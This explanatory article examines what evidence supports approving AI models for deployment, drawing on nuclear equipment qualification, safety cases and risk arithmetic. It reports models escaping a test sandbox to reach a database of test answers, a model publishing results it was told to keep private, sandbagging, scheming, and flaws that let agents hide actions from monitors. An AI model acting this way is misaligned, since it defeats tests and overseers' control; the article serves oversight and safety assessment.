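# Evidence for approving AI models for deployment: analysis, limited testing, operating experience and expert judgement

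## What a deployment sign-off decides, and the four kinds of evidence

A deployment sign-off is a recorded decision by a named person or body to approve an AI model, such as the large language model behind a chat assistant or coding tool, for use in a stated way. The decision is hard because no set of tests covers every situation in which a model will be used. A general-purpose model accepts almost any text as input, some of its users want to misuse it, and the worst harms are rare enough that testers would not expect to see one. Whoever signs therefore needs other evidence as well. Older engineering fields, including nuclear power, had to work out what that evidence could be long before language models existed.

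### A system in a stated use

A deployment sign-off covers a system, which includes the model and its tools, permissions, filters, monitoring and users. The same model may answer questions in a chat window behind a content filter and also run a company's email account with authority to issue refunds. Approving the chat assistant does not justify approving the email agent.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for models that could contribute to severe harm, OpenAI reassesses an existing model if the way people can use it changes significantly and the old reports no longer fit. OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and releasing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which outsiders can then run and alter. The required safeguards also depend on the type of deployment. Once a model reaches the "High"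 level in cybersecurity, roughly the point where it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, OpenAI requires safeguards against malicious users before external deployment. For large-scale internal deployment, it requires safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully.

A sign-off also covers only the harms that somebody examined. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how the company's practices meet Californian and European rules, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Both thresholds are far above the harms that most buyers worry about. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient notes learns little from either document about how often a summary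 will leave out an allergy. The hospital needs its own claim (the statement that the evidence must support), which specifies the harm, how often it may occur at most, the use and the time period.

### Who signs

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on a model and recommends what to do. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. A committee of the board can review these decisions and demand reports, but under OpenAI's framework only the board itself can reverse them.

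These rules are changing. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no model at "Critical", the level above High, and that it expected to update the framework before it had one. By August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's Astra model as the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

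Buyers and governments, as well as developers, can make sign-off decisions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists building, deploying, procuring and licensing a system as separate go/no-go decisions. Buyers decide on procurement. A buyer connects the model to its own databases, staff and customers, so it signs off on a system that the developer never assembled, usually with less knowledge of how the developer trained the model. Governments decide on licensing, as with nuclear plants in the United States. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI documents its risk assessments and reports on them to meet legal duties, but it still decides for itself whether to deploy.

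### Internal use, limited release and general release

Each level of access to a model calls for a separate decision. In internal use, only the developer's staff work with the model. In a limited release, selected outsiders can also use it, and in a general release, almost anyone who opens an account can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, includes a research stage before internal use, in which the developer confines the model to sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep it away from outside networks.

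The events of July 2026 make it hard to treat internal use as the safe stage. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI reported within a week, both involving models the public never had access to. During a test of hacking ability, models without their usual guardrails escaped an isolated environment and broke into a database containing the answers to the test at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content. In the other incident, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them on a public website. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to an aircraft on a test flight falling on people who were not passengers.

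An internal system has fewer users than a public one, but it may have much broader access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November document, notes that staff can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. Researchers also work with variants that lack the public version's guardrails. Evidence that a filtered chat product is safe is therefore not enough to decide whether employees should let the unfiltered model work freely in the company's code.

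With a limited release, the developer can argue that the people who get the model will not use it to cause the harm in question. OpenAI calls this trust-based access, and the developer can support the claim with identity checks, rate limits and a gradual widening of the user group. With a general release, this argument mostly no longer applies, and the developer has to show that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model or that monitoring will catch them in time. If the developer releases the weights, it cannot count on monitoring either, because the model runs on other people's machines.

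### Evaluations and safety cases

An evaluation tests a model's abilities or behaviour under conditions chosen by the tester. OpenAI's evaluations for biological weapons, for instance, cover five stages from the first idea to the release of an agent, with problems such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Testers try to bring out the most that the model can do, which is called elicitation. They use its most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds. A scaffold is software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving.

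An evaluation yields an observation, and someone has to argue from it to a decision. A safety case is a document that sets out this argument. Buhl and colleagues define it as an argument, in explicit steps from evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. It has four parts: the scope in which it holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence. The writer bears the burden of proof, since the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

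Their sketch for an imaginary model shows the form. Anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI monitor flags suspicious activity to staff. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, and the evidence includes evaluations, attacks by outside testers and forecasts of how far later improvements could raise the model's abilities. The safety case expires once those improvements exceed a stated allowance, and the developer must then write a new one. Normally the developer writes the safety case, a separate reviewer challenges it, and a decision-maker receives the result.

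Buhl, Sett and their co-authors acknowledge that some critics think safety cases give false assurance, and they found little empirical evidence of how well the method works. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. They list open questions, including how to word the top-level claim and how far evaluation results generalise. Developers are adopting safety cases anyway. IT之家 reports that OpenAI is introducing safety cases that demand stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

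### Four routes in a nuclear rule

Some electrical equipment in a nuclear plant has to work during an accident, to help shut the reactor down or keep radioactive material in. Nobody can stage a real accident in a working plant to test it. Before 1971, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), qualification rested on the components being of "high industrial quality", which comes close to trusting the maker's reputation. Industry standards followed, and then in 1983 a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.49 (eCFR, *Environmental qualification of electric equipment important to safety for nuclear power plants*). Paragraph (f) of the rule lists four ways to qualify an item, which means showing that it will perform its function under the conditions it must withstand.

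| Route in 50.49(f) | What someone has observed | What analysis must add |
|---|---|---|
| Test of an identical item | The same equipment under identical or similar conditions | Nothing if the conditions were identical; otherwise, that the difference in conditions does not matter |
| Test of a similar item | Related equipment under test | That the result holds for the item in question |
| Experience with identical or similar equipment | Equipment at work under similar conditions | That the record carries over to this item and this place |
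| Analysis combined with partial test data | Some of the relevant behaviour | The rest of the case, on assumptions that the data support |

Only a test of the identical item under identical conditions needs no analysis. A long operating record with the same equipment still needs it, because the plant operator has to argue that the conditions were similar enough. The rule calls this a "supporting analysis", meaning reasoning that evidence from one item or setting holds for another. Analysis alone is not enough either, because the fourth route requires test data to go with it. NRC's *Supporting Statement for 10 CFR 50 Section 50.49* calls testing "the primary method of qualification".

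Even in the exempt case, the test depends on a good deal of reasoning done beforehand. The test conditions have to match the most severe accident in which the equipment must work, and engineers mostly have to calculate the temperatures and pressures of that accident because they cannot measure them. The test item should also be as worn as it would be at the end of its installed life. The rule permits artificial ageing, but this helps only if it does the same damage as decades of service. The rule also adds margins for unquantified uncertainty.

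Expert judgement is not one of the four routes, but accepting the analysis requires it. The eCFR text doesn't define "similar", so an engineer has to decide whether two motors are alike in the respects that matter, and a reviewer has to agree. Another paragraph calls for attention to combined effects, such as heat and radiation acting together, when these "are believed to have a significant effect", so someone has to judge whether the effect is likely to be significant.

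The routes yield three kinds of evidence, and judgement makes a fourth. For AI they look like this:

- Engineering analysis reasons from a system's design, limits and training record to what it can or will do.
- Limited testing consists of evaluations, which sample a small part of the situations that the system will meet.
- Operating experience is the record of what a model did in real use, together with the amount of use and the failures found.
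- Expert judgement is the opinion of people with relevant knowledge, both as evidence on questions that the other three leave open and as the means of deciding whether a supporting analysis is good enough.

AI developers already use all four kinds of evidence, though they seldom group them this way. OpenAI lists evaluations, expert consultation, insights from other deployed models and monitoring after release among the sources for its risk assessments. Its decision on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards) "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

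Some of OpenAI's practices follow the nuclear routes quite closely. If an earlier model stayed below the High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a compressed or fine-tuned version, unless there is reason to believe that ability has risen significantly. This is reliance on a similar item, supported by the presumption that small changes have small effects. The earlier model serves as a reference model, an assessed model with which developers compare a new one. OpenAI may also combine analysis with partial test data by arguing that a model cannot cause harm because it has no access to the necessary channels, and then having testers attack the barriers. The Hugging Face break-in shows how such a case can fail, and IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since concluded that it cannot rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models.

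### Where the comparison breaks

Rule 50.49 covers electrical equipment and contains no method for qualifying software. The NRC (2007) limits "environmental qualification" to showing that equipment can do its job under demanding environmental conditions, so a controller could pass and still run a faulty program. People approving AI models can follow the same practice of stating which evidence they have and what argument connects it to the case at hand, but that argument is weaker for AI, for three reasons.

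The rule for electrical equipment can list the influences that matter (temperature, pressure, humidity, chemicals, radiation, ageing, submergence and their combinations) because engineers understand how each one damages materials. When they argue that a result for one cable holds for another, they can point to the insulation and how it breaks down. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model. Two prompts that look alike to a person may produce very different behaviour, and no established theory predicts which differences matter. Unlike a cable, a model may also perform differently under test than in use, a possibility that OpenAI tracks as "sandbagging".

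Equipment also comes in stable types, and margins allow for the small differences between units from one production line. Developers retrain AI models, and they and their customers change the instructions, tools and scaffolds around them, sometimes within weeks of an assessment. The product may keep the same name throughout. A nuclear operator can therefore have some confidence that the equipment in the plant is what was tested, but a company that reaches a model over the internet may not be able to.

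The operator of a nuclear plant works from a specified set of accidents and qualifies each item of equipment for the most severe one in which it must function. AI developers also write down threat scenarios, but they have no grounds for calling any of them the worst. Buhl and colleagues point out that frontier models are usually made widely available to many users, who use them in open-ended ways. Some of these users persistently look for requests that get past a model's safeguards, a deliberate search for weaknesses that plant equipment does not face in an accident.

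These differences make it almost impossible to approve a general-purpose model without supporting analysis. Testers cannot reproduce the conditions of use because nobody can specify them, and the system may have changed by the time people use it. Nearly every AI sign-off therefore depends on extrapolating from one system or setting to another, with much less theory to support the extrapolation than a nuclear engineer would have.

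## Stating the claim that the evidence must support

The claim "the model is safe to release" is too vague to guide a sign-off, because nobody could say what result would prove it wrong. Two reviewers could agree with it while imagining different users, harms and even systems.

Nuclear plant operators have to be more exact. The eCFR requires them to keep a file for each item of equipment, stating how the item must perform during and after an accident, the voltage and load at which it can do so, and the conditions where it is located. A claim about an AI system similarly needs to specify the system boundary, the users and uses, the harm, the highest tolerable rate or severity of that harm, the period, and a margin for whatever nobody has quantified.

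### The parts of a usable claim

If a hospital wants a model to summarise patient notes, its claim has to say which version of the model it means, what instructions the model gets, which records it can read and who checks the output. A claim that defines the system loosely can leave out much of it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sketches a realistic internal deployment of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with eleven components, including memory, access controls, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind's evaluations had tested only one of the eleven, the language model. Other components can supply what the model lacks, for example when a memory store keeps details of the network from one session to the next, so a claim that is true of the model can be false of the system.

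Who uses the model, and for what, affects the consequences of a failure. A ward doctor who knows the patient may notice a missing allergy, while a clerk copying the summary into a referral letter probably won't. The harm also needs a definition clear enough that two people looking at the same summary would agree on whether it had occurred. "Omits a drug allergy recorded in the notes" is clear enough, unlike "is clinically unsafe".

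A tolerable failure rate means little without a unit, such as failures per use or per year. If each use fails with probability *p*, then *N* uses should produce *pN* failures on average, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At one failure in 1,000 uses, a hospital that produces 20,000 summaries should expect 20 omissions, and a public chatbot with a million conversations a day should expect 1,000 failures a day. For catastrophes, the tolerable rate per use becomes extremely small. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl, Sett and their co-authors limit the yearly probability of an event with a thousand deaths to one in ten million. For a system with a billion conversations a year, that allows one such event in 10^16 conversations, a rate that no programme of tests could confirm. Capping the severity is sometimes easier. If an agent's permissions limit each refund to £50,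 we can know without measuring its error rate that one wrong refund will cost at most £50.

The period can follow the nuclear rule on ageing. If engineers cannot practicably age a test item to its full installed life, they may qualify it for a shorter "designated life". The operator must replace or refurbish the item when that life ends, unless further qualification shows that it has additional life. An AI claim can likewise have an end date, along with a list of changes that end it sooner.

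Paragraph (e)(8) of the rule requires margins for unquantified uncertainty, such as variations in production and inaccurate test instruments. Engineers must add these margins on top of any cautious assumptions they made when working out the local conditions, unless someone can quantify those assumptions and show that they already contain enough margin.

The hospital has similar sources of error. Its test notes may be tidier than real ones, and the staff who mark the test summaries will miss some omissions. It might therefore tolerate one omission in 1,000 but require the tests to support a rate of one in 2,000. The factor of two is a judgement, not a result derived from theory. Developers of frontier models seldom give a number at all. OpenAI refers to "appropriate safety margins" and gives a decision rule as its example. It has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this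 out. Setting a numerical margin also requires some idea of how large the error might be. If a model deliberately does worse in tests than in use, a factor of two may be far too small.

With these parts in place, the hospital can replace "the model is safe to release" with something like this:

> Version 4.2 of the summariser, used with the hospital's current instructions and read-only access to patient records, omits a recorded drug allergy from at most 1 in 1,000 discharge summaries, counted before the ward doctor checks them. The claim holds for six months or 20,000 summaries, whichever comes first, and lapses if the supplier changes the model. Test results must support a rate of 1 in 2,000.

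Evidence can now contradict the claim. The wording also reveals a disagreement that the word "safe" would have hidden. At the permitted rate, 20 summaries will omit a patient's allergy, and if doctors catch nine in ten of these omissions, they will miss two. Some people at the hospital may think two is too many, and they can say so before the release.

### Four forms of claim

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the claims, arguments and evidence in AI safety cases into types, and warns that real cases mix them. When deciding whether to sign off a model, it helps to separate four forms of claim because they fail in different ways.

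**The model cannot cause the harm.** The developer must show that the harm requires certain abilities and that the model lacks them even when testers try hard to bring them out. This argument does not depend on filters working or users being honest. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that its models' own limitations had, until then, given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. The argument becomes harder to make as models become more capable.

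**Safeguards prevent the harm.** Here the developer accepts that the model has, or may have, the dangerous ability. OpenAI's procedure is to list the plausible ways the harm could occur, assign safeguards to each, and choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. The developer must also state what the safeguards are not meant to prevent. Anthropic did this for the protections it introduced in May 2025. They are meant to stop extended, end-to-end help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "universal jailbreaks", which are attacks that consistently get such help past the guardrails. They are not meant to stop someone from learning the formula for sarin, so a tester who extracts it has not refuted the claim.

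Developers usually rely on several layers of safeguards, so the claim depends on how often they all fail on the same request. When OpenAI tested whether its Astra model could be talked into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a separate filter missed one in ten of the requests that Astra failed to refuse, 0.85% of all requests would get past both. But the filter might miss far more than one in ten, because a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get it past the filter. Even at 0.85% per attempt, someone who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 57% chance of getting through at least once, so the developer also needs evidence that it would notice and block the account before an attempt succeeded.

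**The model is no riskier than one already in use.** This claim is popular because it doesn't need an absolute standard. But as Lee and colleagues point out, developers often compare AI systems with people or software that nobody formally certified. A model approved this way can be as risky as the older system was. Even with the same failure rate, a new model used ten times as much will cause ten times as many failures, and so more harm. If each release is also allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases could raise the risk to 2.6 times the original. Comparing every release with the same reference model avoids this.

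OpenAI's version of the argument depends on what other companies do. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

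**The benefit outweighs the added risk.** This claim accepts that risk will rise, so it requires comparable estimates of benefit and harm, and a statement of who receives each. The hospital could weigh the hours doctors save against the allergies missed, although patients would bear the risk. For Astra, OpenAI argues that models with advanced hacking skills should help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. Yet under the 2025 framework, its Safety Advisory Group judges safeguards not on benefit but on the model's capability, the associated risks, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the baseline risk from other companies' models.

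| Form of claim | Frequent, mild harm (errors in summaries) | Rare, catastrophic harm (help with a biological weapon) |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do the harm | Seldom arguable, unless engineering analysis shows that permissions rule out the action | Limited testing with strong elicitation; expert judgement on which abilities the harm requires |
| Safeguards prevent it | Limited testing on ordinary cases, then operating experience with a known detection rate | Engineering analysis of access and permissions; limited testing by skilled attackers; expert judgement on what real attackers would try |
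| No riskier than a model in use | Operating experience of both systems on the same tasks | Limited testing of both for dangerous ability; analysis of differences in access; operating experience of attempted misuse |
| Benefit outweighs added risk | Operating experience or trials that count benefits and harms | Expert judgement on probability and severity, and a value judgement that no evidence settles |

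Operating experience provides most of the evidence for the middle column and much less for the right-hand one. A model can run for years without a catastrophe and still be far too dangerous, because even an unacceptably high catastrophe rate would usually produce no catastrophes in that time.

### Who has to prove what

Evaluations often don't show clearly whether a model is above or below a threshold. What happens to the model then depends on the burden of proof. If the rule is "approve unless danger is shown", the developer releases it with ordinary protections. If the rule is "add safeguards unless danger is ruled out", the developer strengthens the protections or delays the release.

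Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections as a precaution, without knowing whether the model needed them. Its policy required such protections for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below one. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had found that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the level of protection called ASL-3, but had begun preparing it for later models. The ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 included classifiers that screen prompts and answers for weapons-related content, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the weights. Anthropic ruled out a need for the level above, and said that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further evaluation showed that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

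OpenAI reached a similar point on 6 August 2026, after several days of internal evaluations of Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, said that the results and expert assessments meant OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems when given a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

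By 1 September OpenAI had evidence that the suspicion was correct and Astra met the threshold. Experts had watched it find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turn them into a working attack that ran commands on the host computer. If the company had waited for that demonstration before strengthening its controls, it would have worked with a Critical model under the weaker ones for more than three weeks. After the demonstration, OpenAI could not claim that Astra lacked the ability, so it based the 3 September release on a claim about safeguards. It judged that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but did not quantify "sufficiently" in its 1 September announcement.

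Precautions take resources and slow work even when they turn out to be justified. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports an estimated 20% more computing for the model activity that OpenAI monitors, as well as substantial engineering work and delays to research. Some of this followed from the Hugging Face break-in rather than the Astra finding. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop users' legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. If Astra had been harmless, the precautions would have achieved very little.

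Wrongly clearing a dangerous model can do far more harm than wrongly restricting a safe one, and some of the damage may be permanent. Let *p* be the probability that a release without extra safeguards leads to a harmful incident, *L* the loss from that incident, *r* the share of the risk that the safeguards would remove, and *C* their cost. On expected losses alone, the safeguards are worth adding when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose they cost $50 million and remove 80% of the risk. For a $1 billion incident, they are worth adding once *p* exceeds about 6%. For a $200 billion incident, the scale that OpenAI's 2025 framework calls severe, the threshold is about 0.03%.

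Weak evidence of danger can therefore justify safeguards against a catastrophe that it would not justify against a minor fault. Nobody can estimate *p* that precisely, and the developer bears most of *C* while outsiders bear most of *L*. These are good reasons to set the burden of proof before a release date gives the developer an incentive to prefer one answer.

The precautionary rule also has a weakness, because nobody can rule out a danger completely. A developer that took the rule literally would have to add every safeguard to every model, but a loose reading would let it declare almost any danger ruled out. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added a caveat about confidently ruling out that possibility. "Does not cross" and "confidently ruled out" are different standards, so a developer has to state which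 one its claim uses and how much confidence it requires.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The top-level claim was that "AI model X", used in "deployment Y", could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned. The argument was that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (a working knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm. Evaluations indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

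Barrett and five colleagues spent about four person-months on their review. They read the safety case alongside DeepMind's safety framework and the document describing the model, looked for ways harm could occur, tested each step of the logic, and built arguments for the opposite conclusion. Their contact with DeepMind was limited to a clarification of the top-level claim at the start and a chance to comment on a draft. They praised the case as unusually explicit, which also made it possible to find so many gaps.

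Several of the gaps were missing parts of the claim. "Model X" and "deployment Y" were placeholders. DeepMind did not say whether the system included tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant its own staff or all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. It did not define severe harm in the safety case, though in another paper it described such harms as "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to set the exact threshold. The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves, as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also found no target for how far the risk had to fall.

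DeepMind also did not say how confident anyone should be in the claim. It wrote "almost certainly incapable" in the abstract but an unqualified "could not" in the diagram of the argument. The reviewers judged the evaluations moderate evidence that the model lacked the abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in deployment. DeepMind extended the case to immediate successors within four months but named no measurable condition that would end it sooner. Barrett and colleagues thought this a serious omission because developers are working to improve planning and awareness of context, which make models more useful but also undermine the case.

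The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, a single change reached a privileged system and ordinary checks failed to stop it, although nobody had hidden anything. CrowdStrike is the stronger example, since Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they do not show how a scheming model would behave, but they show that a person or program with the right access can cause enormous damage without stealth.

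An important limit of the review is that Barrett and colleagues held the case to the standard of a deployment decision without being able to establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or had written it as research. Some of the missing material may also exist unpublished. Their first recommendation is to narrow the top-level claim to harm through scheming in a specified deployment, or to add arguments for the other kinds of harm that the wording covers. This would take little effort whether the case was used for a deployment decision or written as research.

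## Engineering analysis: what can be shown from the design

An approver can establish some things about a system without knowing what the model in it will do. For example, if a refund agent has no way to pay out more than £2,000 a day, its daily losses from refunds cannot exceed that amount. Engineering analysis is strongest for limits like this one, which are outside the model. It is weaker for the chain of events between an output and a harm, and weakest for the model itself.

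### Limits outside the model

The £2,000 daily cap on refunds works only if the payment system enforces it. An instruction to the agent not to exceed the cap depends on the model following it, and a persistent customer may persuade the model not to. If the payment system rejects every refund that would take the day's total over £2,000, enforcement doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. The approver can read the code that does this and then try to exceed the cap.

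A limit bounds only the quantity it applies to. With a cap of £50 per refund and no daily total, an agent that issues ten refunds a minute can lose £30,000 in an hour. Monitoring may not stop it much sooner. Help Net Security reports that, under rules adopted in August 2026, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If a critical security boundary is at stake, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent may therefore run for about an hour even when everything goes to plan, so the hard limits have to keep an hour's damage tolerable.

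Permissions also don't prevent some harms. Read-only access stops the hospital's summariser from altering a patient's record, but the summariser can still leave out an allergy. The refund cap limits losses to £2,000 only if the agent has no other way to spend money. If the agent can open a file that contains a staff password, or email customers promises that the company must honour, the company could lose more. Most of the work in this kind of analysis is listing every account, tool and network connection the agent can reach, including the ones nobody meant to give it.

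The same reasoning applies to keeping a model off the internet. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 disproved the assumption that isolation would contain OpenAI's models during testing. OpenAI has since rebuilt its research systems with sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape.

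These attempts have found real vulnerabilities. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed, and training resumed on 1 October. The exercise also found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool widely used on the web. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew that the error was a security problem, but no new version had come out. A company that had installed every published update would still have been vulnerable, so confirming that its software was up to date would have been a poor basis for a sign-off.

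METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found more vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes, so until someone repeats the attacks, an approver has only OpenAI's word that the vulnerabilities were patched.

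A failed attempt to escape a sandbox is informative only if the attacker was capable enough to find a weakness. If last year's model cannot get out, that is weak evidence that a stronger one can't, so the developer has to repeat the test as models improve. It also has to repeat the test when engineers change the environment. In September, a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited internet access, and an analysis of the intended design would not have shown that error.

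### From an output to a harm

Hazard analysis lists the events that must occur for a bad summary to injure a patient, along with what could cause or stop each one. Doctors fail to notice two of the 20 omitted allergies that the hospital's claim permits. If someone later prescribes the dangerous drug to one in 20 of the affected patients, and pharmacists stop half of those prescriptions, the expected number of patients who receive the drug is 2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05 in six months, or one every ten years.

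Only the first of these numbers is about the model. The hospital can check the others against its own records and use the chain to see which of them matters most. If doctors stop checking because the summaries are nearly always right, all 20 omissions go undetected, and the expected figure rises to one patient a year.

For rare and deliberate harms, nobody has records like the hospital's. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to build the chain anyway for criminals and states that use AI to attack computers. They went through six steps:

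1. They chose nine scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method. The scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by a state.
2. They expressed yearly damage in each scenario as the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.
3. They estimated these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. The numbers came from government agencies, law enforcement, security companies and past cases, and an expert reviewed each model.
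4. They took two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of what an AI can do.
5. They gathered estimates of how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for ransomware attacks on small firms, and a language model playing five imaginary experts supplied the numbers for the other scenarios.
6. They turned the estimates into probability distributions and sampled from them many times, which gives a spread of possible yearly losses and not a single figure.

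The probability of success in step 2 is itself a product, because an attacker has to get through every stage. If an attack has ten stages and each works 80% of the time, given success in the earlier ones, the whole attack works 11% of the time. At 90% per stage, it works 35% of the time. AI assistance that modestly raises the success rate at every stage can therefore triple the number of successful attacks. Similarly, an expert who estimates 90% for every stage when the true rate is 80% will overstate the overall probability by the same factor.

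With the best AI available in late 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and below it in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the two decreases partly to their method. The language model often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which removed the rare, very expensive outcomes that raise an average.

The estimates are very uncertain. For ransomware against small firms, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times the language model's. The human estimates also had such a long tail that the average loss was higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They hope that publishing numbers will let experts find exactly where they disagree, which is hard when everyone writes "moderate risk".

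Their models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so an approver can't use them to estimate how much a restricted release would help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) similarly multiplies attack volume, success and damage, but then scales the harm according to who can get the model. It starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It considers a model about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what public release allows.

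This implies that public release would add about $67 billion of harm a year. Because the added harm grows in proportion to the starting estimate, the 1.5% would become 7.5% at the low end of the interval and 0.75% at the high end. This tenfold range understates the uncertainty, since Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves for illustration. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

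I would be a mistake to dismiss the exercise for that reason, though.

A promise to "limit access to trusted users" can be stated as the measured rate at which false identities, stolen accounts and jailbreaks get through, which an auditor can check.

### Layers that fail together

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that everyone recommends layers of safeguards but "nobody says what a layer is worth". Working out a layer's value takes only a short calculation, and the result depends almost entirely on whether the layers fail independently.

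Suppose an AI system has three layers of protection: the model's own refusals, a filter on its answers, and a monitor that blocks suspicious requests. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses have a common cause that defeats all three layers. That cause lets through 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks. The remaining misses, 9% of attacks for each layer, are independent and coincide in about 0.09³ = 0.07% of attacks. The total is about 1.1%, more than ten times the first figure. In general, if each of *n* layers misses a share *m* of attacks, and a fraction *β* of those misses has a common cause, roughly *βm* + ((1 − *β*)*m*)^*n* of attacks get through.

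| Layers | Each layer misses | Share of misses with a common cause | Attacks that get past every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | None | 0.10% |
| 3 | 10% | 1 in 10 | 1.07% |
| 4 | 10% | 1 in 10 | 1.01% |
| 3 | 5% | 1 in 10 | 0.51% |
| 3 | 10% | 1 in 100 | 0.20% |

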